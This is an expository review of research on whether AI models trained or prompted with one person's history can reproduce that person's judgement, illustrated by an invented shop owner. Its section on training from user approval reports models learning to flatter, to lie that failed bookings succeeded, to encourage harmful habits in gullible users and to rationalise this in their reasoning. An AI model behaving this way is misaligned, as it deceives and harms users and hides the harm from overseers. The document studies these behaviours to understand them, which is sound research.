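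The failure does not prove that weights cannot hold such judgement, because the model had no way of knowing who was in the room. The training data were also missing many of the relevant examples. Weinberg knew the app was recording him, so he avoided swearing and dark jokes, and he went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour. The researchers then filtered out 269 messages with an automatic test for offensive language. A person's sense of when a risky remark is acceptable shows most clearly in the risky remarks they make, and these were the ones most likely to be missing. Ruth might likewise keep her frankest thoughts about her employee out of any record she knew would train a model.

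### Individual text, ordinary answers

*From Retrieval to Weights* (Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, measured individuality and answers separately. The researchers used the Google search histories of 150 people to collect the web pages they had visited. They then trained an adapter for Qwen3-0.6B on each person's pages, using DoRA, a variant of LoRA. The participants had also answered 36 multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, so the researchers could test whether each adapter moved the model towards its owner's answers.

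First they tested whether the adapters had learned anything individual. They measured how much each adapter reduced the model's surprise at pages from the same person that it had not seen in training. Surprise here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token, measured in nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms. The adapters reduced it by 0.380 nats per token on average, which makes a typical token about 46% more probable. They then measured the same reduction on pages from 20 other people and subtracted it:

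individual advantage = 0.380 − 0.273 = 0.107 nats per token

Each adapter made a typical token about 46% more probable on its owner's pages and about 31% more probable on other people's. Nearly three quarters of the improvement on the owner's pages would have helped with anyone's pages, and the rest was specific to the owner. This wrong-user control changes the text and keeps the adapter the same, so differences in quality between adapters don't affect the comparison. But Wigbels and colleagues did not match the pages by subject, so much of the advantage on the owner's pages may come from topic, as it did in the news categorisation experiments.

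For the knowledge questions, agreement on correct answers reveals little about a person, because everyone who knows the answer gives the same one. Mistakes are more personal. Wigbels and colleagues therefore looked at the questions each participant got wrong and computed what they call error alignment:

error alignment = change in the probability of the wrong option the person chose − average change for the other two wrong options

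One question is what mitosis is for. The right answer is the multiplication of cells during growth, and the wrong options include reproduction and the regulation of metabolism. Suppose a participant chose reproduction. With invented numbers, training might lower the probability of that option from 30% to 26%, lower each of the other wrong options from 20% to 18%, and raise the right answer from 30% to 38%. Error alignment is then −4 − (−2), or −2 percentage points. The model has become more accurate, but the probability of this participant's mistake has fallen more than that of each other mistake. A positive value would mean that the adapter had shifted the model's errors towards the participant's.

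The actual average was −1.7 percentage points. The model gave the participant's wrong answer slightly more probability than the other wrong answers before training, and slightly less afterwards. One possible reason is that people tend to pick the most tempting wrong answers, and a better-informed model would lower the probability of those the most. The adapters did make the model better informed, since they raised the probability of the right answer on questions that participants had answered correctly. But the model's top answer matched the participant's on 33.7% of questions before training and 32.9% after, a difference that could be due to chance. Retrieving passages from the person's pages barely helped either.

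Wigbels and colleagues suggest that people visit many pages without retaining what is on them, so an adapter can contain knowledge its owner lacks. They call this tentative, because ordinary web text might have improved the model's answers in the same way, whoever had read it. They did not compare the results with those from another person's adapter, which would have helped to settle this. The model was also very small and answered only about a third of the questions correctly, while three quarters of the participants got more than 55% right. A model that far behind can hardly reproduce what someone knows, though a larger one might do better.

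These questions also tested knowledge rather than judgement, and reading a page takes much less judgement than sending a letter or turning down a job. An adapter trained on Ruth's browsing might learn about leather and commercial leases without any evidence of how she treats the people who work for her. Her own letters would be better material, although an adapter could still predict them well from facts and style alone.

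The adapters in this experiment captured something specific to each person, but they did not bring the model's answers closer to that person's own. The message studies have a similar gap, because a reply can sound right to a friend without containing the decision the person would make. Guo and colleagues asked for opinions, but their judges ranked wording and content together. Wigbels and colleagues scored choices separately from wording, but they asked about facts rather than opinions.

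## Predicting what a particular person will answer

Survey questions and moral dilemmas avoid both problems. They ask for opinions or decisions, and the answer is a number or a choice, so phrasing cannot affect the score. But a model can still score well on one person by predicting what most people would say. Most of the fine-tuning in these studies also pooled many people's answers, which limits what it can show about training on one person's history.

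### The parts of an answer

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, separate what is personal in an answer from what is not. Their method treats each answer as a sum:

answer = item mean + general tendency + person-by-item signal + noise

The item mean is the average human answer to the question. The general tendency is how far this person's answers usually fall above or below the average, whatever the question. The person-by-item signal is the remaining part of the answer that stays the same when the person answers the same question again, and noise is the part that changes.

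Suppose Ruth rates her agreement with two statements from 0 to 100. All the numbers are invented.

| Statement | Item mean | General tendency | Person-by-item signal | Noise | Ruth's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm should pay a struggling supplier early | 40 | +10 | +12 | +3 | 65 |
| A firm should take any profitable order it can fill | 70 | +10 | −12 | −4 | 64 |

A month later the noise might be −3 and +4, and she would answer 59 and 72. A model that predicts the item means, 40 and 70, misses her first answers by 25 and 6 points. Adding her general tendency to agree with statements gives 50 and 80, which is closer on the first statement but further on the second. To predict 62 and 68, the model must account for Ruth caring more than most people about suppliers and less about profitable orders. These differences on particular topics are the part of an answer closest to user-specific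 judgement.

The person-by-item signal also includes personal tastes that are not judgement. Ahn and colleagues mention someone who, compared with most people, likes jazz but dislikes coriander. Such tastes are stable, but they may be unrelated to the person's other choices, so a history of those choices might not reveal them.

### How much of a person the models recover

Separating the stable part from the noise requires answers from people who were asked the same questions twice. The public data set Twin-2K-500 contains answers from 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions about their personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. The last of its four survey rounds repeated 88 earlier questions. Ahn and colleagues analysed 49 of these, which people had answered twice, about four weeks apart.

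The variance around the item means was 61.2% stable and 38.8% noise. The person-by-item signal made up 54.8 percentage points of the stable part, and the general tendency only 6.4. The 61.2% is the test-retest ceiling, since no predictor can explain more unless its predictions track the noise.

GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, had each participant's other answers in its input and explained 5.3% of the variance. It recovered about a third of the general tendency but only about a tenth of the person-by-item signal. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of that signal, and would have recovered more if they had contained no noise. The 58% shows that the model missed real signal, but it is not a realistic target for new cases, because Ruth has no earlier answer to a question she has never faced.

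This failure doesn't show up in ordinary accuracy scores. By the usual measure, the model predicted people's answers 89.0% as accurately as the people repeated them, but predicting the average answer to each question for everyone reached 92.6%. This baseline also beat the language model in the three other data sets that Ahn and colleagues examined. They found six earlier papers that compared predictions with individual participants' answers across several questions, and none reported the baseline.

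The model recovered 13.4 points of person-by-item signal on ten questions about support for public policies, but only 0.4 points on 29 questions outside that task. People's answers to both sets contained about the same amount of stable signal. The participants' records included their party and political ideology, which may explain the difference. If so, Ruth's record would help with the question about her employee only to the extent that it bears on how she treats people.

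The records also contained predictive information that GPT-4.1-mini missed. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a simple statistical model, to the same records and to other participants' answers to the question being predicted. It explained 15.4% of the variance, about three times as much as GPT-4.1-mini. The regression could learn from other people's answers which ones tend to go together, such as that people who save carefully also avoid certain risks. An adapter trained only on Ruth's history would have to get such connections from the shared base model, because one person's record cannot show how people differ.

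### New questions for the same people

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested predictions on questions less similar to those in the record. They invited Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job. GPT-4.1 predicted each person's answers from the information in its input.

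| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, with random answers instead of a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the answer scale. The correlation is calculated across people for each question, so predicting a question's average answer for everyone cannot raise it. Even without personal information, the correlation is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.

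The difference in accuracy between a model given the full record and one given only 14 demographic facts was not statistically significant, but the full record did improve the correlation between predicted and actual answers. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen using an example of two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model with only demographics might predict 3 for both, while a model with the full record might predict 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point for each person, but only the second puts the two people in the right order.

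Even with the full record, the model's predictions were closer to its own default answers than to the person's real ones. Correlations were also lower where one answer was more socially acceptable than another, and the model seemed to favour the acceptable one. So a model might predict that Ruth would tell an employee plainly about his mistakes, whatever her record suggests, because that sounds more admirable than quietly moving him to simpler work.

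As a wrong-user control, Ahn and colleagues swapped these predictions between participants. With the full record, the model's predictions explained 4.44% of the variance around the item means when matched to the right person, but never more than 0.036% in 10,000 attempts at swapping. The predictions therefore reflected something specific to each person or to people like them. Demographics alone explained 2.19%, so group information alone could account for about half of the result.

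The records may also have contained little that helps predict answers to the new questions. Peng and colleagues trained a separate XGBoost model for each outcome, using everyone's full records and the answers of up to 650 other participants. The correlation between the models' predictions and people's real answers still stayed below 0.29. Personality tests and economic games may help little in predicting who would share a particular article.

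### Fine-tuning on many people's answers

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' Twin-2K-500 answers and tested it on the new studies. The Twin-2K-500 paper fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on the records of 500 participants. Ahn and colleagues measured how much person-by-item signal each model recovered, in percentage points of the variance around the item means. Fine-tuning lowered the recovered signal from 4.31 to 1.71 points in the new studies and from 5.67 to 0.52 points in Twin-2K-500.

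Each team fine-tuned a single model on many people's answers and used it for everyone, so these results do not settle whether a per-user adapter would work. They do bear on whether pooled training teaches a general ability to predict people's responses, as it seemed to in the flight experiments. The main flight tests used the same kind of choice as the training, whereas the new studies asked people about topics that the training answers had not covered.

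After fine-tuning, GPT-4.1's predictions for a typical question had 93% of the spread of human answers, up from 63%. But it assigned these more varied answers to the wrong people, and it became worse at predicting which questions would get high or low answers on average. Peng and colleagues found that it also followed instructions less well, so the training may have damaged the model in a way that explains some of the lost accuracy.

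Ahn and colleagues found a similar limit in Socrates, a 14-billion-parameter model that another team had fine-tuned on 170 social science experiments. One version explained 7.57% of the variance around each question's mean answer in those experiments, but only 0.73% in 40 experiments held out from training. GPT-4o-mini, without this fine-tuning, explained 1.50% and 1.77% respectively. Socrates had learned a good deal about how people differ in their answers to particular questions, but almost none of it carried over to new questions.

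Centaur is a much larger attempt to train a model on human choices. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, it is Meta's Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The fine-tuning improved its predictions for new participants, and it also generalises to new tasks. But when Peng and colleagues gave Centaur the participants' records, it predicted their answers less well than GPT did. They suggest that the underlying Llama model or the way they formatted the questions may explain the result. Because Centaur and GPT have different base models, comparing them cannot isolate the effect of training on choices. Centaur, too, is a single model for everyone.

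### Facebook posts and survey histories

Most users have never answered 500 survey questions, but many have written a lot of ordinary text. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people, averaging about 870 words each. The models were GPT-4 and three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and the researchers did not fine-tune them. The models answered a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person, and the researchers compared the scores with the person's real ones on a scale from 1 to 5.

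The posts helped in some cases. Llama's average error on agreeableness fell from 1.33 to 0.68 when it had the posts and answered the whole questionnaire at once. In other cases the posts made little difference or made the predictions worse. GPT-4's error on openness was 0.50 with the posts and 0.58 without, but two of the smaller models reached 0.47 without them.

GPT-4's error in predicting openness also varied widely between people. It was about 0.2 for the quarter of users who scored highest and 1.1 for the quarter who scored lowest. Most of these users were fairly open to new experiences, so a model that predicts high openness for everyone will look accurate on average but be wrong about the people who are not open. Giving the models more of a person's posts did not reliably reduce the error.

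Kinzinger and Hartmann report much better results from a long-running German household survey. For each of 500 people, they gave open models up to several hundred of the person's past answers and tested the models on 183 other questions. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best correlation across people was 0.590, about three times what Peng and colleagues found. The raw questions and answers also worked better than a written summary, at least when the models were given the complete history.

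The high correlation probably does not mean that the models had captured people's judgement, because the survey covers matters such as employment, family, household equipment and use of time, where one answer often predicts another. For example, someone who reports having no children will predictably spend no time on childcare. The personal history was again only in the input, and Kinzinger and Hartmann did not train any model on one respondent's data alone.

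### Twenty decisions about kidneys

Moral dilemmas require people to weigh one consideration against another, as Ruth must with her employee. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) used data from 132 people who had each made 40 decisions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependent children. The participants were choosing between strangers, whereas a later section discusses predicting patients' choices about their own treatment.

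Eight language models received 20 of a person's decisions in their input and predicted the other 20. For comparison, the researchers fitted a separate decision tree and small neural network for each person, using the same 20 decisions the language models received.

| Predictor | Without the person's decisions | With 20 of them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9% | 54.4% |
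| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.2% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5% | 64.2% |
| Decision tree fitted to the person | | 76.6% |
| Small neural network fitted to the person | | 82.4% |

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by more than two points, and some models got worse. The small network did far better with the same information. This looks like strong support for training on one person over giving a model their history in context, although the comparison didn't include a language model trained on one person.

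Much of the gap has little to do with the individual. In another experiment, Dickerson and colleagues pooled 30 decisions from each of the 132 people and fine-tuned language models on them with LoRA. The accuracy of one model, Qwen-3-14B, on each person's last ten decisions rose from 58.0% to 76.7%. Nothing in its input identified the person, so it could learn only what people in general prefer, such as how strongly they favour the lighter drinker. A small network trained on the pooled data reached 76.6% and a decision tree 77.6%.

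The decision trees fitted to individuals were therefore no better than one tree for everybody. The individual networks beat the pooled network by about six points. This is the best estimate here of how much fitting to the person added, but it is rough because the two experiments tested different numbers of decisions. Fitting each network to another person's 20 decisions would have given a cleaner comparison.

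The individual networks had a larger advantage when people could also choose to flip a coin, reaching 76.1% compared with 66.6% for the pooled network. Some people may flip coins readily and others almost never, and a model can learn how often a person flips without learning how they choose between an older patient and a heavier drinker.

Twenty decisions were enough because each case could be described by a few numbers. A network that has learned how someone weighs age against drinking cannot process Ruth's question. A language model can, but the ones tested, all from 2024 and 2025, made poor use of the examples. A per-user adapter might both process her question and learn well from the examples, but this experiment doesn't settle whether it would.

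### Verdicts on other people's conflicts

In *Towards Characterizing Subjectivity of Individuals through Modeling Value Conflicts and Trade-offs*, Lee and Goldwasser (2025) trained separate language models for individuals. They used a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The eight most active commenters had each left 1,782 to 2,857 verdicts, which the researchers reduced to "acceptable" or "unacceptable". They fine-tuned several small models on 60% of each person's verdicts and tested them on another 30%.

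They compared these with SOLAR, their own method, which leaves the weights of GPT-4o unchanged. SOLAR first identifies which values conflict in a new situation, such as personal freedom and family duty. It then retrieves five past cases in which the commenter faced a similar conflict, and GPT-4o predicts the verdict from these. For a quarrel about a wedding, an ordinary search would find other weddings, while SOLAR might find a dispute about money or family. When Ruth asks about the employee, this kind of retrieval might find her early payment to the supplier.

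The scores below are F1 scores averaged over the two verdicts, so a model gains little by always predicting the more common one. A perfect score is 100, and guessing gives roughly 50. In the disputed cases, less than 70% of the forum agreed on a verdict.

| Method | All cases | Disputed cases |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned on the person | 70.9 | 56.3 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the person | 70.5 | 60.0 |
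| GPT-4o with random comments by other people | 72.2 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4o with random comments by the person | 75.0 | 55.4 |
| GPT-4o with the person's comments on similar situations | 76.8 | 55.7 |
| SOLAR | 78.1 | 60.6 |

Using random comments from the person instead of from other people added almost three points, both overall and in the disputed cases. This wrong-user control suggests a small benefit from knowing the individual. SOLAR added another three points overall, but some of that gain could have come from seeing any sensible person's views on a similar conflict. Lee and Goldwasser did not try SOLAR with another commenter's history.

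Overall, retrieval beat training by about seven points. But GPT-4o is far larger than RoBERTa and DeBERTa and has learned much more about what people find acceptable, so this comparison is weak evidence on whether to train on a person's history or retrieve from it. The disputed cases are more informative, because general knowledge helps less when people disagree. On those cases, RoBERTa came within a point of SOLAR and scored more than four points higher than GPT-4o prompted with the person's comments on similar situations. A small model trained on one person's history can evidently compete with a much stronger model given a few of that person's comments.

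Lee and Goldwasser are sceptical of the trained models because the models did badly on two commenters who rarely condemned anyone. In disputed cases, RoBERTa scored 49.4 on these two and SOLAR scored 64.2. They conclude that the models had learned superficial associations instead of the person's reasons. Scarce data could also explain the low scores, since the two commenters gave only 269 unfavourable verdicts in total. Testing each trained model on another commenter's verdicts would have shown how much of its performance was specific to the original commenter.

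None of these commenters judged the same conflict twice, so the test-retest ceiling is unknown. A score of 60 on disputed cases may be closer to the limit than it looks. Each model was also trained on more than a thousand verdicts of the same kind as those in the test, which Ruth's history could not supply.

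## What training on user approval teaches

The Reddit commenters in the previous section judged other people's conduct. An assistant's history with its user also contains reactions to the assistant, such as a thumbs-up, a thank-you or an irritated reply. These show how the user felt about an answer at the time. A model trained on them could learn to judge well for that user or to win agreement.

Suppose Ruth writes that she plans to move the employee to simpler jobs without telling them why. One reply praises her tact and drafts the new schedule. Another reminds her that she twice regretted putting off a hard conversation with her landlord, and advises her to speak to the employee this week. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that she would give the first reply a thumbs-up 80% of the time and the second 40%, but a month later would be glad to have followed the first 30% of the time and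 the second 60%. Training on her thumbs-up makes the first reply more likely, because she approves of flattery more often than correct advice she doesn't want to hear.

Ruth usually approves of replies that benefit her, since she likes accurate quotations and dislikes letters with the wrong date. But training favours the replies she approves of most, including those that get more approval than they deserve. Ruth and her sister may also like different things. An adapter trained on Ruth's approval could therefore be specific to her, pass a wrong-user control, and still give her worse advice than the original model.

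### Learning which users to exploit

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far such training can go wrong. They trained Llama 3 8B on feedback from simulated users in four settings:

- The user tells a chatbot therapist about a problem such as gambling, and wants encouragement to continue.
- The user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails, and only the assistant can see the error.
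- The user asks whether to try something risky for the first time.
- The user asks a political question that reveals their own opinion.

Another language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model to make replies from the thumbs-up conversations more likely and those from the thumbs-down conversations less likely, then repeated the process with new conversations. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging theft and drug use, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreeing with extreme political views.

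Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging theft, so Williams and colleagues also ran the therapy setting with a mixed population in which only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model's input contained notes on each user's character, labelled as the assistant's memory, and these described the users who rewarded it as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when such users made up only 2% of the population, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

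The model also learned to exploit susceptible users when the notes did not mention gullibility. In another test, the notes differed only in saying that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to exploit the users who liked red. It learned this faster than it had with the notes about gullibility, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. When the notes and opening messages were identical for both groups, the model had to tell them apart during the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with other users.

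A wrong-user control would find a large effect here, because replacing the notes about a user who likes red with notes about one who likes blue would change the advice. But the model has only learned which kind of person rewards bad advice, and it would treat everyone who likes red in the same way. This general rule is stored in the weights, and the model uses the notes in its input to determine whom the rule applies to. Without those notes, the model generally behaved well. So training can make a model's behaviour depend on the user without giving it good judgement about that user, or even storing anything about them in the weights.

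Reading the model's explanations would not have exposed the problem. When Williams and colleagues had it reason in writing before replying, it almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user's wellbeing. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery, often showed no change after training. The researchers also used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the trained model from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

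Williams and colleagues expected a separate adapter for each user to make these effects worse, but did not test this. If an adapter were trained only on a susceptible user's feedback, there would be no feedback from other users to counteract it. But a separate adapter might reduce flattery for someone who consistently rewards honest criticism. Ruth is in between, because she has asked for objections late at night but resents them once she has made a promise.

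### How real users' feedback affects training

These simulations show what can happen, but not how often it happens with real feedback. In PRISM-X, fine-tuning on real people's ratings made models more sycophantic. A much larger case came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

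OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

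The same update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. The episode is good evidence that user approval can contribute to sycophancy, but it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. It also involved one model shared by everyone, so it can't show what training on a single user's ratings would do.

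Before OpenAI released the model, some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. Asking Ruth whether she likes her adapter would likewise be a poor way to find out whether it had learned to flatter her.

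People do not always reward agreement, though. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026) examined three datasets of human choices between AI replies. They used a language model to grade how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

| Collection | Preferred reply agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
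| HH-RLHF (paid workers choosing the more helpful reply) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (votes by users of a public website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (people in five countries, chosen to study diverse values) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

People preferred agreement only slightly on average, and often when the user was right. The collections differed most on moral and interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid. On these claims, people in Chatbot Arena preferred agreement by 23.4 percentage points, while people in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. Ruth's question about her employee is also interpersonal. The amount of flattery a model would learn from her approval may depend on how the assistant asks her to rate replies, since a quick vote could favour a different answer from a considered judgement of quality.

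Replacing the user with an AI judge, as many of the experiments on conversations did, doesn't remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 qualities that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and empathy. For each quality, they compared a small Llama model trained with a judge that rewarded it against a version whose judge rewarded the opposite. Rewarding the quality produced more unwarranted agreement in all 20 cases, on average 39.9% compared with 36.9%. The difference is modest, but it came only from changing the judge's instructions.

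Meta has used large-scale data on user behaviour to train its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team developed 15 successive versions to make the chatbots more engaging. The team mainly used a reward model trained on paid annotators' choices to predict which replies people prefer. They found signals from ordinary users noisy, and used predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation only to select training examples.

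Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement. The exception, version 12, had the best results from the reward model, which scored its replies above those of the previous version 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users. Yet the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model could not score reliably. The reward model therefore failed to predict even what users would respond to, let alone what was good for them. A reward model for Ruth alone would have far less data and could be more prone to this error.

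### Agreement from context alone

An assistant can flatter its user without having learned anything from that user's approval. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 requests each. They then gave these conversations to several models as input, without changing the models' weights, and asked the models for advice on ten personal conflicts.

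The conflicts came from the Reddit forum that Lee and Goldwasser used. The forum had decided that the person asking was in the wrong in every case, so Jain and colleagues counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest any wrongdoing. They also tested the models with a written memory profile of each student instead of the conversations.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with the user's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
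|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The profiles had a larger effect than the conversations in three of the five models. They came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect this instruction mattered more than the information about the user. In the two models where they checked, the effect did not depend on how well the model understood the student's personality. Conversations unrelated to the student also increased sycophancy, by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Much of the extra agreement was therefore not based on judgement about the particular student.

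The result was different for political explanations. Students rated how closely each explanation reflected their own views, and including their conversations in the input made no significant difference on average. But when the model could infer a student's views accurately, its explanations moved closer to those views. Context can therefore produce both general flattery and mirroring of a particular user's views.

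Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested context on a larger scale, but with invented users. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular user, and tried them on 14 models. The right user's profile raised unwarranted agreement by 7 points on average, while another user's profile made little difference. This wrong-user control may not show a personal effect, because the researchers wrote each message for one user, so the other profile would often have been less relevant to the subject. Conversations with personal content also raised agreement by about 2 points, even when they came from a different user.

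The models also agreed inappropriately more often when a message signalled that the user did not want disagreement (34%, compared with 14% for users who seemed open to it). They evidently respond to signs of how welcome an objection would be, as an assistant for Ruth would also need to do. But an assistant with good judgement would sometimes still raise the objection, using those signs to choose a better moment or softer wording. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests the related ability to tell when to use a memory of the user and when to limit, update or ignore it.

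If Ruth's assistant becomes more agreeable over two years, training on her approval may not be the cause, because a growing profile could have the same effect without changing the weights. We could test this by removing her history and notes from the input to see whether the flattery remains, and by comparing the adapted model with the original to see whether the adapter caused it. The weights still matter even when context triggers the flattery, because the right user's profile raised unwarranted agreement by only 0.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6 but by 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. This difference comes from how their developers built and trained them before either model received anything about the user.

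### What companies offer in late 2026

The memory features of ChatGPT and Claude, as the companies' pages describe them, add information to the model's input and do not train separate weights for each user. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from January 2026, explains that a released model's weights are frozen, so telling the model that it did well does not change them.

Engram (2026) launched in June with $98 million in funding to build what it calls a learned memory for organisations. It trains models on a customer's information in advance, so they don't have to reread the same documents for every request. According to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*, its first product is a service for AI agents in large shared workspaces. Its research with Harvey, an early partner, combines knowledge stored in a model's weights with written notes and document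 search.

Engram claims that its models match or outperform leading ones while using up to 100 times fewer tokens. That would not be evidence of user-specific judgement. The customer is an organisation, and a model could answer questions about its documents well without learning how any one employee makes decisions. In *Memory and Continual Learning*, an interview published by Sequoia Capital, one of Engram's investors, the founders compare the product to an employee who has been at a company for several years. They also imagine a future in which everyone has their own model that is always training. Such an employee would probably know when a manager wants to hear an objection, but Engram's launch claims do not cover that ability.

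First Person Labs focuses more directly on individuals. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that the company thinks models can be personalized further than they are by ChatGPT's memory or by the notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, takes on users' preferences and feedback. The company could pursue that aim by training weights for each user or by writing better notes. It does not appear to have published a technical description or any test of whether its models can make decisions as a particular user would.

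## Conceptual objections and the replies to them

Better data and training might fix many of the failures in these experiments. Some critics think this would not be enough, either because past behaviour is the wrong evidence for someone's judgement or because what a model learns from it would not be judgement. If the critics are right, Ruth's adapter would still lack her judgement, however well it was trained.

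### Many rules fit the same record

A user's interaction history contains a limited number of decisions. Many rules fit all of them but predict different next decisions. Fine-tuning selects one of these rules, and nothing in the history guarantees that it is the one the user follows.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) compares two possible worlds to show that if a system only observes a person, her archive may not identify the action she would prefer, however long it is. Suppose Ruth has a double with exactly the same record up to today. Tomorrow Ruth will tell her employee plainly what she has seen, while the double will quietly move her own employee to simpler jobs. The same training on the same record gives the same adapter, so it predicts the same choice for both women and is wrong about one of them.

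Mistakes make the problem harder. What people do depends both on what they value and on how well they act on it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. In symbols,

behaviour = p(R)

where R scores each outcome by how much the person values it, and p is the process that turns these values into choices, including any haste, fear or habit. Now reverse all the values, giving −R, and replace p with a process that acts as if every value were its opposite. The two changes cancel out, and the behaviour stays the same.

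At least three explanations therefore fit the two occasions when Ruth put off a hard conversation with her landlord. She may value peace and pursue it competently. She may value candour but lose her nerve. Or she may hate peace and reliably bring about the opposite of what she wants. The last is absurd, but a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule it out, because absurd explanations can be as simple as sensible ones. The choice between the first two affects whether a model should suggest that she move her employee quietly or talk to him.

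Seeing more of a user's actions may not help a model tell that user's preferences from their biases. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that an observer cannot tell a fixed bias from a preference by watching a person's actions alone. It leaves open whether watching could be enough when the bias changes with the person's beliefs.

Yet people interpret one another every day, because they assume that others are broadly like themselves. A language model trained on human writing learns the same assumptions and would rate it unlikely that Ruth hates peace. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows how much such assumptions can add. In its setting, an observer watches someone who is still learning to choose well. If the observer assumes only that the learner's mistakes become less and less serious on average, it can work out the learner's favourite action in each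 situation but nothing general about the other options. If it assumes that the learner makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, following a particular formula, it can also estimate how much better one option is than another. That estimate is good only for situations the learner has often been in, and the formula is not realistic for people. The question about Ruth depends on how strongly she values loyalty compared with quality, and she has never been in a situation like this one with her staff.

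Shared assumptions also favour whatever is most common among people, and they do not rule out either ordinary explanation of her delays. This fits GPT-4.1-mini's poor recovery of the person-by-item signal.

Stated reasons can further narrow the possible explanations for a user's choices. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot learning which box to pick up. Each box can be described by two numbers, its size and its redness. If the user always prefers a large red box (1, 1) to a small blue one (0, 0), a model that scores boxes by size and one that scores them by redness both fit every choice. But the two models disagree about whether the user would prefer a large blue box (1, 0) or a small red one (0, 1).

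A short explanation, such as "because it picks up the large box", shows why a person prefers one robot action to another. Hwang and colleagues represent actions as vectors and convert the explanation into a direction in the same space. They split each action's vector into a part along this direction and a remainder, then train the model to predict the preference mainly from the first part. In simulated robot tasks, models trained with explanations were up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives when correlations in the training data no longer held.

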